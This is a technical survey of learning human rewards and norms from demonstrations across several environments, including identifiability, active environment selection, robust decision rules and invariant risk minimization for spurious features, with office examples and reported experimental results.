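We can remove some of these ambiguities by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The weights are then the only unknowns, and most of the reward changes that don't affect behaviour are impossible because no choice of weights would produce them.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a 400-state economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. Two environments that differed only in how volatile productivity was gave a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. That leaves 247 numbers in the reward undetermined, besides the constant. Productivity, the exogenous variable, had 20 values, which accounts for only 19 of the 247. Most of the rest presumably remain because the two environments were so similar. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward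 depended on just three features (output, remaining capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to recover it exactly. This included the constant, because no weighting of the features gives the same reward everywhere.

Sometimes restricting the reward makes the second environment unnecessary. If we assume that the employee's reward depends only on whether the cabinet is locked, we can rule out the second column of the first table, and the environment with a working lock is enough to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues note that the general condition for this is the same as the one for two discount factors.

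But this is an assumption about what we wanted to find out. Someone who likes the act of locking behaves the same way at a working lock, so a learner that makes this assumption will conclude that she wants the cabinet locked, and no data from that cabinet will contradict it. The assumption also fits many norms poorly, because they concern what people do and not just how things end up. A rule against reading a colleague's letters forbids the act even if the letters are put back in their envelopes afterwards.

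### Good behaviour in a third environment

We don't need to recover the whole reward if we only want an assistant to behave well in one new office. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalize to a third if every reward that fits the first two demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in the third. This holds if and only if a demonstrator in the third environment would tell us nothing more about the reward. We can check this without demonstrations from the third environment by comparing the rank of the stacked matrix with and without that environment's dynamics. If the condition fails, some reward that fits all our data leads to worse behaviour in the third environment.

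We can't learn how much the employee dislikes rain, but we don't need to in a third town where she can't control the weather either, because she behaves the same there whether she hates rain or loves it. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrations under four wind patterns did not identify the reward but were enough to learn optimal behaviour under other patterns, and that adding a fifth made no difference. In the model of the firm, a reward learned from two environments with mild fluctuations generalized to one with fluctuations at least 15 times as large.

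Larian and colleagues describe two environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. If we can collect data in only one environment, we should choose the one where people's choices lead to more varied outcomes.

### What if the premises are false?

The theorems assume that we know the dynamics, that demonstrators follow the noise formula, and that they all have the same reward. To see how much the results depend on these assumptions, suppose that the second lock has the opposite effect 10% of the time and that the employee wants the cabinet locked. Each row of the next table shows the reward the learner would infer from unlimited data if it made all three assumptions but one was false.

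| What is true | Leaves it locked | Unlocks it | Leaves it open | Locks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the premises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She thinks the lock fails 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Her choices are twice as noisy at the faulty lock | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| A colleague who cares twice as much works there | 0.6 | −3 | 0 | 3.6 |

In the second row, the learner knows the dynamics perfectly, but the employee doesn't. Rawat and Rust describe these methods as inferring preferences from people who maximize reward given their beliefs about what their actions lead to. A dataset with a second environment should therefore record how long each person has worked in it, because newcomers may still be acting on what was true in the first.

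The third row matters because the noise makes identification possible. Someone who never made errors would lock an open cabinet every time under either motive, as long as the lock worked more often than not. The two motives would look the same until p passed one half, although the rank test succeeds for any p above zero. Rolland and colleagues note that their results do not cover people who always take the best action, or who usually do and otherwise choose at random, because such choices don't show how much better one action is than another. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour can also look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. The employee may leave the cabinet open when she can hear a colleague coming to use it, and she may hear less in the room with the faulty lock.

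The harm from errors of this kind can be limited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is mainly about choosing environments, proves that its guarantees still hold with imperfect demonstrators, but with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrators fall short of the best behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have a similar result.

In the last row, the learner infers that people enjoy locking the cabinet, which is true of neither employee. Two environments offer some protection against this, because Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no single reward may fit both demonstrators. With 18 states and 5 actions, the two policies contain 144 independent numbers and the reward only 89, apart from the constant, so the data could contradict the assumption of a shared reward in 55 ways. The cabinet example has only one such check.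 The person's overall readiness to turn the key, added up over both states, must be the same at both locks. This check would reveal a colleague who found turning keys tiresome, but it misses all three of the false premises in the table.

The safest design has the same person work in both environments. Rolland and colleagues mention a version in which a person's environment changes and the person adapts. For example, an office might compare how its staff behaved before and after it replaced its mail system, provided nothing else about their work changed.

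### The whole reward, with the norm still inside it

Even when every premise holds, these theorems guarantee only that the total reward can be recovered, not that it can be split into a norm and a task goal. The employee's exact value of 1 for a locked cabinet could still come from an office rule, a client's request or her own caution, none of which depends on how well the lock works.

Knowing the total is still useful because it removes the potential shaping that could make a careful step look bad and a leak look good. Differences in her rewards across tasks then reflect the tasks rather than their dynamics. Comparing people is harder if each person worked in a different environment, because the theorems then have to assume that everyone wants the same things.

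## Choosing environments, and acting when several rewards still fit

An office that wants to watch its staff work under several mail systems has to pay for every demonstration. The theorems about two environments give conditions under which a pair can identify the reward, but a pair that barely meets them can require dozens of times as many observations as a good one. Choosing the environments carefully is therefore worth the effort if they are cheap to set up and people's time is expensive.

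### Looking for the place where the current guess does worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick each environment after seeing the earlier demonstrations. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards R. For each available environment T, it finds the policy π with the smallest expected shortfall, and it then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that smallest shortfall is largest:

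max over T, min over π: E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here V* is the highest value achievable in T under R, V is the value π achieves, and the average is over the learner's beliefs about R. If the result is zero, the average of the rewards the learner still considers possible leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

One test of this used a maze with three goal squares and some lava, where the learner could move the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations never reveal the other two. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes it had chosen, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three mazes with randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals.

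Kleine Buening and colleagues also learned rewards from 50 demonstrations in a continuous maze and for three simulated bodies. The table shows how policies trained on those rewards scored in unseen variants. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
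| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Chosen environments beat a single one on all four tasks. But chosen and random environments differed by at most about 1.5 standard errors, in either direction, so these results are better evidence for varying the environment than for choosing it. The method also has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs, and the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

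### Information as curvature

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues provide such guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. They measure the information that an environment P gives about w by the curvature of the optimal value:

H_P(w) = ∇²V*_P(w).

This is the matrix of second derivatives of V*_P, the highest value a demonstrator can achieve in P, including the bonus for randomness that makes noisy choice optimal.

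A choice between two options shows why curvature measures information. If the options have rewards a and b, the value under standard noise is log(eᵃ + eᵇ). Its second derivative with respect to a is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first option. If an employee picks each option half the time, the curvature is 0.25. If she picks the first 99% of the time, it is about 0.01, and we need about 25 times as many demonstrations to estimate the difference in reward equally well, because a small change in reward affects her choices much less than when she is undecided.

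Some changes to the weights, such as potential shaping or a different reward in an unreachable state, have no curvature, so no number of demonstrations in P will reveal them. The remaining directions make up the identifiable subspace of P. Adding up these subspaces over all the available environments gives everything the learner could find out from those environments.

### A tour of the environments, then the largest gain

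The learner adds up the information from its first k demonstrations to get a total H_k. The information gain of an environment is the most that it would add in any direction v, relative to what the learner already has there:

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v).

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the learned reward's shortfall in P is at most about g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The learner should therefore ask for its next demonstration in the environment with the most left to reveal, because that is also where the learned reward could do worst.

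Suppose an office has ten branches. In nine of them, the mail system sends every message for review automatically, so staff can show how much they mind leaks but not how much they mind skipping review. In the tenth, staff can skip review but the system blocks confidential attachments, so they can show only how much they mind skipping review. Each demonstration gives 0.25 units of information about the attitude staff can show in that branch. After one demonstration per branch, the learner has 2.25 units about leaks and 0.25 about review. Another demonstration in one of the nine has a gain of 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11, while another in the tenth has a gain of 0.25/0.25, or 1.

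The learner therefore goes back to the tenth branch until the two totals are equal, and then alternates. After 100 demonstrations, it has 50 about leaks and 50 about review. A learner that kept visiting the branches in order would have 90 about leaks and 10 about review, and its expected squared error about review would be five times as large.

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the learner starts with a warm-up, visiting the environments in rotation ("round-robin") until its estimate is good enough to judge the gains.

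### What the theorem promises

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every available environment P:

shortfall in P ≤ C · d* · d · log(nm) · log(η d* nm/δ) / (nm).

C is a constant, d is the number of identifiable directions, η measures how closely the demonstrator's choices follow the reward, and d* is d times a measure of how noisy the demonstrations are relative to their information. The warm-up must take at most half the rounds, and m must not be too large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ten times as many demonstrations make the shortfall ten times smaller.

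The limit for active selection depends on d, the number of identifiable directions, and the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The limit for round-robin has the number of environments in place of d. So the theory favours active selection when there are more environments than identifiable directions.

For an environment outside the available set, the limit has a second term:

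shortfall in P ≤ (a term that shrinks like 1/(nm)) + C′ · g⊥(P) · B².

B is the largest possible length of the weight vector, and g⊥(P) is the greatest curvature of P in any direction that no available environment reveals. The second term is the transfer bias. Suppose that staff in an eleventh branch can delete clients' records, which nobody can do in the other ten. More demonstrations in the ten would never show how much people mind deletion, so the bias would remain. A dislike of rain causes no bias, because it doesn't affect anyone's behaviour in any environment.

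Villin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in their experiments, but satisfying the condition on the warm-up with the same settings would take more than ten million. Their theorem explains why the method should work in the long run, but the evidence that it works with small budgets comes from the experiments.

### Random environments and mazes

The first experiments used random decision processes with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 environments to choose from. The environments came in four kinds of sets:

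- **Equivalent:** a reward learned in one environment works perfectly in the others.
- **Similar:** it works well in the others.
- **Uniformly diverse:** it transfers about equally poorly between all pairs.
- **Arbitrarily diverse:** it transfers well between some pairs and badly between others.

When the environments were equivalent, all the methods did about equally well, including those that simply copied the expert. Choosing between environments didn't help, because each one revealed the same things about the reward. In uniformly diverse sets, active selection chose almost the same environments as round-robin. Active selection helped most in arbitrarily diverse sets, where it concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the one that resembled them least.

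The next table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Trained on uniformly diverse set | Trained on arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
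| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse in unseen environments than plain copying. Inferring a reward gave the expected improvement in transfer here only when the data came from several environments.

The uniformly diverse sets were less diverse than planned. Villin and colleagues searched for sets in which the second principal angle between environments was 45°, but the average was below 2°, compared with about 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where all the environments differ strongly from one another.

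The second test used 100 mazes of 49 squares each, all with the same three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection did as well after 20 demonstrations as round-robin did after 100. When a third of the budget went to a warm-up, active selection took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that had no warm-up. The warm-up also raised the worst shortfall by roughly 15% in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

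About a third of the mazes were unsolvable, and active selection often chose them. If the goals are out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, a noisy expert wanders about evenly. This shows that no reachable square is better than another, which helps in mazes where the goals are reachable. The inference depends on the noise model, since an employee with an impossible job might complain or go home instead of trying every option equally often. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information, and their rule avoids them because no policy can do much worse than the best one when there is no reward to earn.

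When an office has to book all its demonstrations in advance, the learner can estimate the gains as if every reward were zero. In the random decision processes, this worked nearly as well as choosing step by step, but it did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

All the experiments used small environments with known dynamics, where a computer can calculate the best behaviour exactly. The theory also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, but it would be hard to list the features that matter to staff in an office. If the learner misjudges how noisy people's choices are, the extra error grows with the square of the misjudgement.

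### What each kind of data leaves open

If only one environment is available, a different kind of data might help. Skalse and colleagues classify each kind of data by which changes to the reward would leave it unchanged, even in unlimited amounts. The table gives their results for a fixed environment.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
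| Noisy choices in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Any change to impossible steps |

Moving reward between next states means raising it for one result of an action and lowering it for another while keeping the average the same. Suppose half the letters an office posts get lost. A reward of 4 for a letter that arrives and 0 for one that doesn't gives the same behaviour as 2 for both. In an office where every letter arrives, posting would be worth 4 under the first reward but 2 under the second. So a reward that fits one environment perfectly can lead to the wrong behaviour in another. The problem disappears if we assume that rewards depend only on the state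 and the action.

Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each rules out some reward that the other allows. But the table shows that two sources from the same environment often don't complement each other in this way. For example, any change to the reward that leaves noisy comparisons of complete runs the same also leaves noisy behaviour the same. So if an office had unlimited comparisons of this kind, recordings of its staff in the same office would not narrow down the reward any further. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

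Even error-free comparisons may not be enough to choose well in the same environment. Suppose an employee can finish a job now, which is worth 1, or ask for an extension, which the client grants half the time. A refusal is worth 0. Asking is worth 1.5 on average if an extension is worth 3, but only 0.75 if an extension is worth 1.5, so it is the better choice only in the first case. Error-free annotators would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

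### Choosing a reward that does tolerably under every candidate

Many methods pick any reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimizing the worst loss over all the candidates:

choose x to minimize max over r of L(r, x).

Here x is the decision, r ranges over every reward that fits the data, and L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. They call the smallest worst-case loss that any choice of x can achieve the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision. This turns Skalse and colleagues' yes-or-no test of whether ambiguity does harm into a measure of how much harm it could do.

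In their example, a learner uses six pieces of feedback from Alice to estimate how much she prefers one way of driving to another. The estimates from the candidate rewards range from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The robust estimate was fairly close to the true value of 0.39, but the data could not show which way of driving Alice preferred, because the range includes both negative and positive values.

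We can apply the same rule to the two rewards that fit the behavior of the employee who could forward a confidential message or draft a summary. In the second office, where the job ends with the draft, the first reward gives −5 for forwarding and 0 for drafting, and the second reward gives 5 for forwarding and −8 for drafting.

| What the assistant does | Loss under the first reward | Loss under the second reward | Worst loss | Average loss |
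|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the message | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Drafts a summary | 0 | 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Asks her first, at a cost of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the assistant can't ask, following the robust rule means forwarding the message, even though the first reward is the true one and forwarding leaks it. If the assistant can choose at random, forwarding 72% of the time lowers the worst loss to 3.6, but the assistant still usually leaks the message. The robust rule protects against the largest loss under any candidate reward, so a single absurd candidate with extreme numbers can determine the decision.

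Asking is best here as long as the loss from asking itself is less than 3.6. Lazzati and Metelli also recommend collecting more feedback when the worst loss is too high. The question has to distinguish between the candidate rewards, though. Asking the employee what she would do in the second office would do this, but asking her to repeat the job in her own office would not, because both rewards predict the same behaviour there.

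### Taking the average candidate

A less cautious approach is to minimize the average loss over the candidates, which is the same as planning with their average reward. The result depends on how we weight the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 is not neutral, because more of those rewards lead to some policies than to others. They choose a set of rewards that gives every policy the same weight. For noisy demonstrators, the average of the candidates then has a simple formula, apart from scale and an added constant:

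r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

Actions that the demonstrator took more often have a higher reward, so a learner that plans with this reward will tend to repeat them, even when they have different effects in a new environment. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, an expert moved around a grid with arrow actions, and the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow. The learner mostly repeated the expert's arrow actions, so it moved in the opposite direction.

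The employee turns the key 71% of the time when she finds the filing cabinet open. The average candidate reward is −0.34 for turning the key and −1.24 for leaving the cabinet open. If turning the key on a different lock leaves an open cabinet open, and leaving the key alone locks it, an assistant using this average will keep turning the key and never lock the cabinet. The average candidate therefore suits rules about acts, such as not reading a colleague's letters, better than norms about results, such as keeping clients' files locked away.

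### When the target environment is known

If we know where the assistant will work, we can use data from that place even before anyone has demonstrated the job there. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has expert demonstrations from a source environment and records of how the target environment responds to actions. They solve the equations for both environments together. If the learner instead estimated the reward first and then planned with it, any failure to fit the source equations would pass directly into the plan. Solving them together cancels this effect to a first approximation, though errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

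They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, solving the equations together cut the squared error in the estimated values of the target's states from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment decisions improved much less, with their shortfall dropping only from 0.171 to 0.168. Their guarantee also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that good behaviour in the target would involve.

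Hao and colleagues select one candidate reward by convention rather than trying to resolve the ambiguity. In their sepsis test, the convention fixed the reward for giving no treatment. Such conventions are common in economics, but they can decide a question we want to answer from the data. If we apply one to the filing cabinet and set the reward for leaving the key alone to 0 in every case, the only reward that fits the employee's behaviour at a working lock is one for the act of locking, even if she only wants the cabinet to be locked.

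## Invariant prediction across data sources, and how many sources it needs

An office could also train its assistant on ratings of past replies. A system that learns to predict approval will use any feature that correlates with it, including spurious features, which predict approval in the data but aren't reasons for it. We can find spurious features by comparing several data sources, which are batches of data collected under different conditions. We then keep the invariant features, which have the same relation to approval in every source.

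*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with a program that learns to recognize cows in photographs by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes something a cow. Researchers usually shuffle such datasets together, which destroys this evidence.

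### Approval, its cause and its consequence

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a rule that every reply must be 100 words long replaces the equation for length.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables. We can read X₁ as how discreet a reply is, Y as how much the staff approve of it, and X₂ as how many copies of it they later save as templates:

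X₁ = noise with variance s
Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose we predict approval from both features. Discretion predicts it with error variance s, and the number of copies predicts it with error variance 1. The best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, which gives 1/(1 + s) for discretion and s/(1 + s) for copies.

| Data | Weight on discretion | Weight on copies |
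|---|---|---|
| Office A (s = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Office B (s = 4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both offices pooled | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Discretion alone, in either office | 1 | 0 |

Only the weights 1 and 0 hold in both offices. An assistant using the pooled weights could raise its predicted approval by saving copies of its replies, without making them more discreet.

In the offices we have data from, the invariant weights are less accurate than the pooled weights, with an average squared error of 2.5 compared with 0.71. But suppose that in a third office s is 1 and people save copies almost at random, with a noise variance of 100. The invariant weights then have a squared error of 1, and the pooled weights have 51.

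An outcome keeps the same relation to the full set of its direct causes under any intervention that doesn't change the outcome's own equation. Its relation to its consequences, or to only some of its direct causes, may change under such interventions.

### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this principle into a statistical test. For every possible set of features, the method checks whether a single regression, with the same coefficients and error distribution, fits all the sources. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the features common to all the remaining sets.

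If each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of reporting anything that isn't a direct cause. The true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every reported feature must belong to it. This guarantee holds for any choice of sources, but if they are chosen badly, the method may report nothing. With a single source, even the empty set passes, so the method reports no causes.

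With 20 features, the method has to search about a million sets. In its basic form, it also assumes that the noise in the outcome is the same in every source and that no hidden confounder (something unrecorded) influences both approval and its causes. In our example, the noise in approval has a variance of 1 in office A and 4 in office B, so the test rejects even the correct set.

### Invariant risk minimization

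Peters and colleagues need a list of meaningful features to test, but a reply reaches the assistant as a string of words. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn the features too. A function Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w predicts the outcome from them. Writing R_e for the average error in source e, the objective has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: in every source e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

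The constraint excludes a Φ that outputs both discretion and copies, because these features need different weights in offices A and B. It allows a Φ that outputs only discretion.

This is hard to solve because each attempt at Φ requires finding the best classifier in every source. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ make the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w, and penalize any source in which changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the error:

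minimize over Φ: Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

The number λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy. If we measure error as half the squared difference, the pooled weights have a slope of 0.31 in office A and −0.31 in office B, so shrinking all the predictions a little would reduce the error in office A, and stretching them a little would reduce it in office B. These slopes cancel in ordinary training on the pooled data, but the penalty squares them before adding them, so both count. The weights 1 and 0 have a slope of zero in both offices.

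Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. A network trained without the penalty classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images. With the penalty, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given the images in grey scored 73.0% on the test data, and no program that ignored colour could expect to exceed 75%.

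### One more source than there are spurious features

Two sources were enough for the digits because colour was the only shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that the number of sources has to grow with the number of spurious features. In their model, the features follow bell curves, the inputs are linear combinations of them, and each source supplies unlimited data. The objective then finds the right predictor if and only if there are more sources than spurious features, apart from rare coincidences. (Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that a similar but larger number of sources would be enough.)

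For example, suppose length and formality are both spurious. In one office, approved replies are on average 3 units longer than rejected ones and 1 unit more formal. In another, they are 1 unit longer and 3 units more formal. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum is on average 4 units higher for approved replies in both offices. If the noise is also the same, the sum passes the invariance constraint, and using it lowers the training error. A third office where both differences are 3 would expose the problem, because the sum would be 6 units higher there. With 1,000 spurious features, we would need more than 1,000 offices.

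For their second result, which allows nonlinear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that ignores the spurious features near the training data and relies on them everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, it can rely on them for less than a trillionth of the training data, so the penalty hardly changes. But in a source far enough from all the others, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and is nearly always wrong if the spurious features point strongly the other way there. To rule it out, the sources would have to cover more or less the whole range of possible conditions, in which case ordinary training should work too. The theorem shows that the objective can't exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

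### When the penalty approves the wrong predictor

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem that more sources don't necessarily solve. In their example, a first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every source. A second feature agrees 80% of the time in one source and 75% in another, but only 10% in a new source. The table gives the errors in the new source, again as half the squared difference.

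| Method | Error in the new source |
|---|---|
| Two-level objective | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty, enforced strictly | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The two-level objective requires each prediction to mean the same thing in every source, but the penalty only tests whether rescaling all the predictions at once would help. The resulting predictor was too cautious in some cases and wrong in others, and these two kinds of error offset each other. This happened separately among the cases where the second feature agreed with the label and among those where it disagreed, so the errors offset each other no matter how often the feature agreed.

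The kind of source still affects which of the approved predictors has the lowest training error. The strict penalty selects the right predictor if the second feature agrees with the label between 29% and 71% of the time, averaged over the sources. We should therefore include sources where a suspected shortcut is weak or reversed, not just sources where it is strong to different degrees.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the strict penalty is very sensitive to sampling error. In another example, the penalty yielded an invariant predictor from three sources, but when they shifted the sources' percentages by at most half a point, it yielded a predictor that output zero for every input. When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with percentages like those in the first example, training with the penalty worked about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder than in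 theory.

### Careful comparisons with ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the result for coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many penalty settings and kept the network that did best on data that included the test source, but they had not tuned ordinary training this way. A real office can't choose settings using data from conditions it hasn't met yet.

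Two of those colleagues later ran a much stricter comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, using three rules for choosing the settings. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training was as good as the best methods available. On four standard datasets, ordinary training's average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points above the best published results, though they used larger networks than most earlier work.

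This is strong evidence against expecting the penalty to help with just any collection of sources, but weaker evidence about whether it helps against shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the sources differ in how the images look but probably not in how the images relate to the labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had also expected ordinary training to do well when people label what they see and agree on the labels, because the input then causes the label. When annotators read a reply and rate it, the reply likewise causes the rating, but a learner can still go wrong if the data lack overlap or include consequences of the rating, such as saved copies of it.

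*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a different explanation for the disappointing results, arguing that such penalties raise the training error too much. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among solutions that already have the lowest training error. This can help when many solutions fit equally well, but the office example has only one best fit, which puts a weight of 0.71 on copies.

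### Getting by with fewer sources

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs far fewer sources under stronger assumptions. The method divides the sources into small groups. With the first group, it keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread, given the label, is the same in every source in the group. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations, using a new group each time. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The number of sources needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so going from 1,000 spurious features to 1,000,000 roughly doubles it. Chen and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimization still fails in this setting if there are no more sources than spurious features.

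The method assumes that the spurious features vary together in a partly random way in each source, and that we know how many features are invariant. It also assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in every source, given the label. Offices A and B violate this last assumption because replies in office B vary more in discretion, so the method could discard discretion itself.

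Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two sources can be enough for the two-level objective if there are finitely many possible inputs and the sources differ by smooth changes in some underlying quantity. The inputs can then be grouped in only finitely many ways, and each wrong grouping would look the same in both sources only by coincidence. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result because their features take continuous values, which lets a learner adjust a combination of features until it matches across sources.

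An office may have one large dataset with no record of where each part came from. Peters and colleagues show that we can split it by anything that is not a consequence of the outcome, such as the date on which a client first wrote. Their guarantee against false causes still holds, although they leave open how many true causes such a split would reveal. A random split is useless because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting by a consequence of the outcome can destroy the invariance. For example, if we compared only replies from office A with the same number of saved copies, the weight on discretion would fall from 1 to 0.5.

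### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that, in earlier experiments with text, treating genres of writing as the sources had brought little benefit, while sources built to differ in a known bias had worked better. They tested the penalty themselves on three tasks: judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They used a fixed language model to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

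For each task, they built two training sources and one test source with each of three kinds of shortcut:

- **A consequence of the label:** they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", that matched the label 70% of the time in one source, 90% in the other and never in the test.
- **A confounder:** a hidden coin flip influenced both the label and a feature of the text. The feature matched the coin 99% and 90% of the time in training and never in the test.
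- **Selection:** they kept texts so that some existing feature, such as length, agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

The table gives accuracy on the test source, first for ordinary training and then with the penalty.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the label | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
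| Confounder | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on new texts from the training sources by 2 to 12 percentage points. It helped more as the gap between the two sources widened, and with no gap there was no difference to detect. Two sources were probably enough because the planted shortcut was almost the only difference between them, so there was roughly one spurious feature to rule out.

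The results for confounders are less secure than they look in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues also report a search over penalty strengths, in which ordinary training beat the penalty at every strength under confounding, in all three tasks and at every level of label noise. They don't explain the discrepancy. They also chose the penalty strength by its accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, a practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about.

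Two further experiments used more natural shortcuts. In short biographies, a person's gender matched the stereotype for their profession 99% of the time in one source, 80% in the other and never in the test data. The penalty raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. It helped most with similar professions, such as professor and psychologist, where the text gave fewer other clues.

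In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted one actor's name mostly into positive reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong penalty reduced this loss to 4.9 points but lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty raised overall accuracy to 74.5% but reduced the loss only to 14.6 points. All these sources were artificial, and the researchers did not retrain the language model itself. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about how to build sources than about how well the penalty would work on the records of two real offices.

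### Which differences help and which are idle

The next table uses the model of discretion, approval and copies to compare different pairs of sources. Any variance that differs between the two offices is 1 in one and 4 in the other, and every other variance is 1 in both. The last two columns show what we would conclude from each method with unlimited data.

| What differs between the offices | Causes reported by invariant causal prediction | Weights from invariant risk minimization (discretion, copies) |
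|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.5, 0.5 |
| How much replies vary in discretion | Discretion | 0.5, 0.5 |
| How noisy approval is | None, because every set fails | 1, 0 |
| How randomly people save copies | None | 1, 0 |
| Both discretion and copying | Discretion | 1, 0 |

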